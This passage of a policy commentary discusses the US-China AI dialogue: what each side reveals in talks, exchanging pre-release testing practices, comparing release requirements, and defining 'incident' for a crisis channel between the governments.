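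In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials defend the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and weaknesses. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to say less in the talks.

Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Bucknall and colleagues consider this one of the riskier subjects, at least if it covers hacking or weapons. Sharing methods for checking whether a test is reliable would reveal much less. Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin in November,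 proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They could compare those rules without sharing test results.

The two governments need to define "incident" before the incident channel can do much. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether the term would mean a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The governments could settle these questions without revealing any secrets. The people at each end would also need quick access to the laboratories, because a trade official in Washington who gets a call about an intrusion in China won't know whether an American company's agents are responsible.
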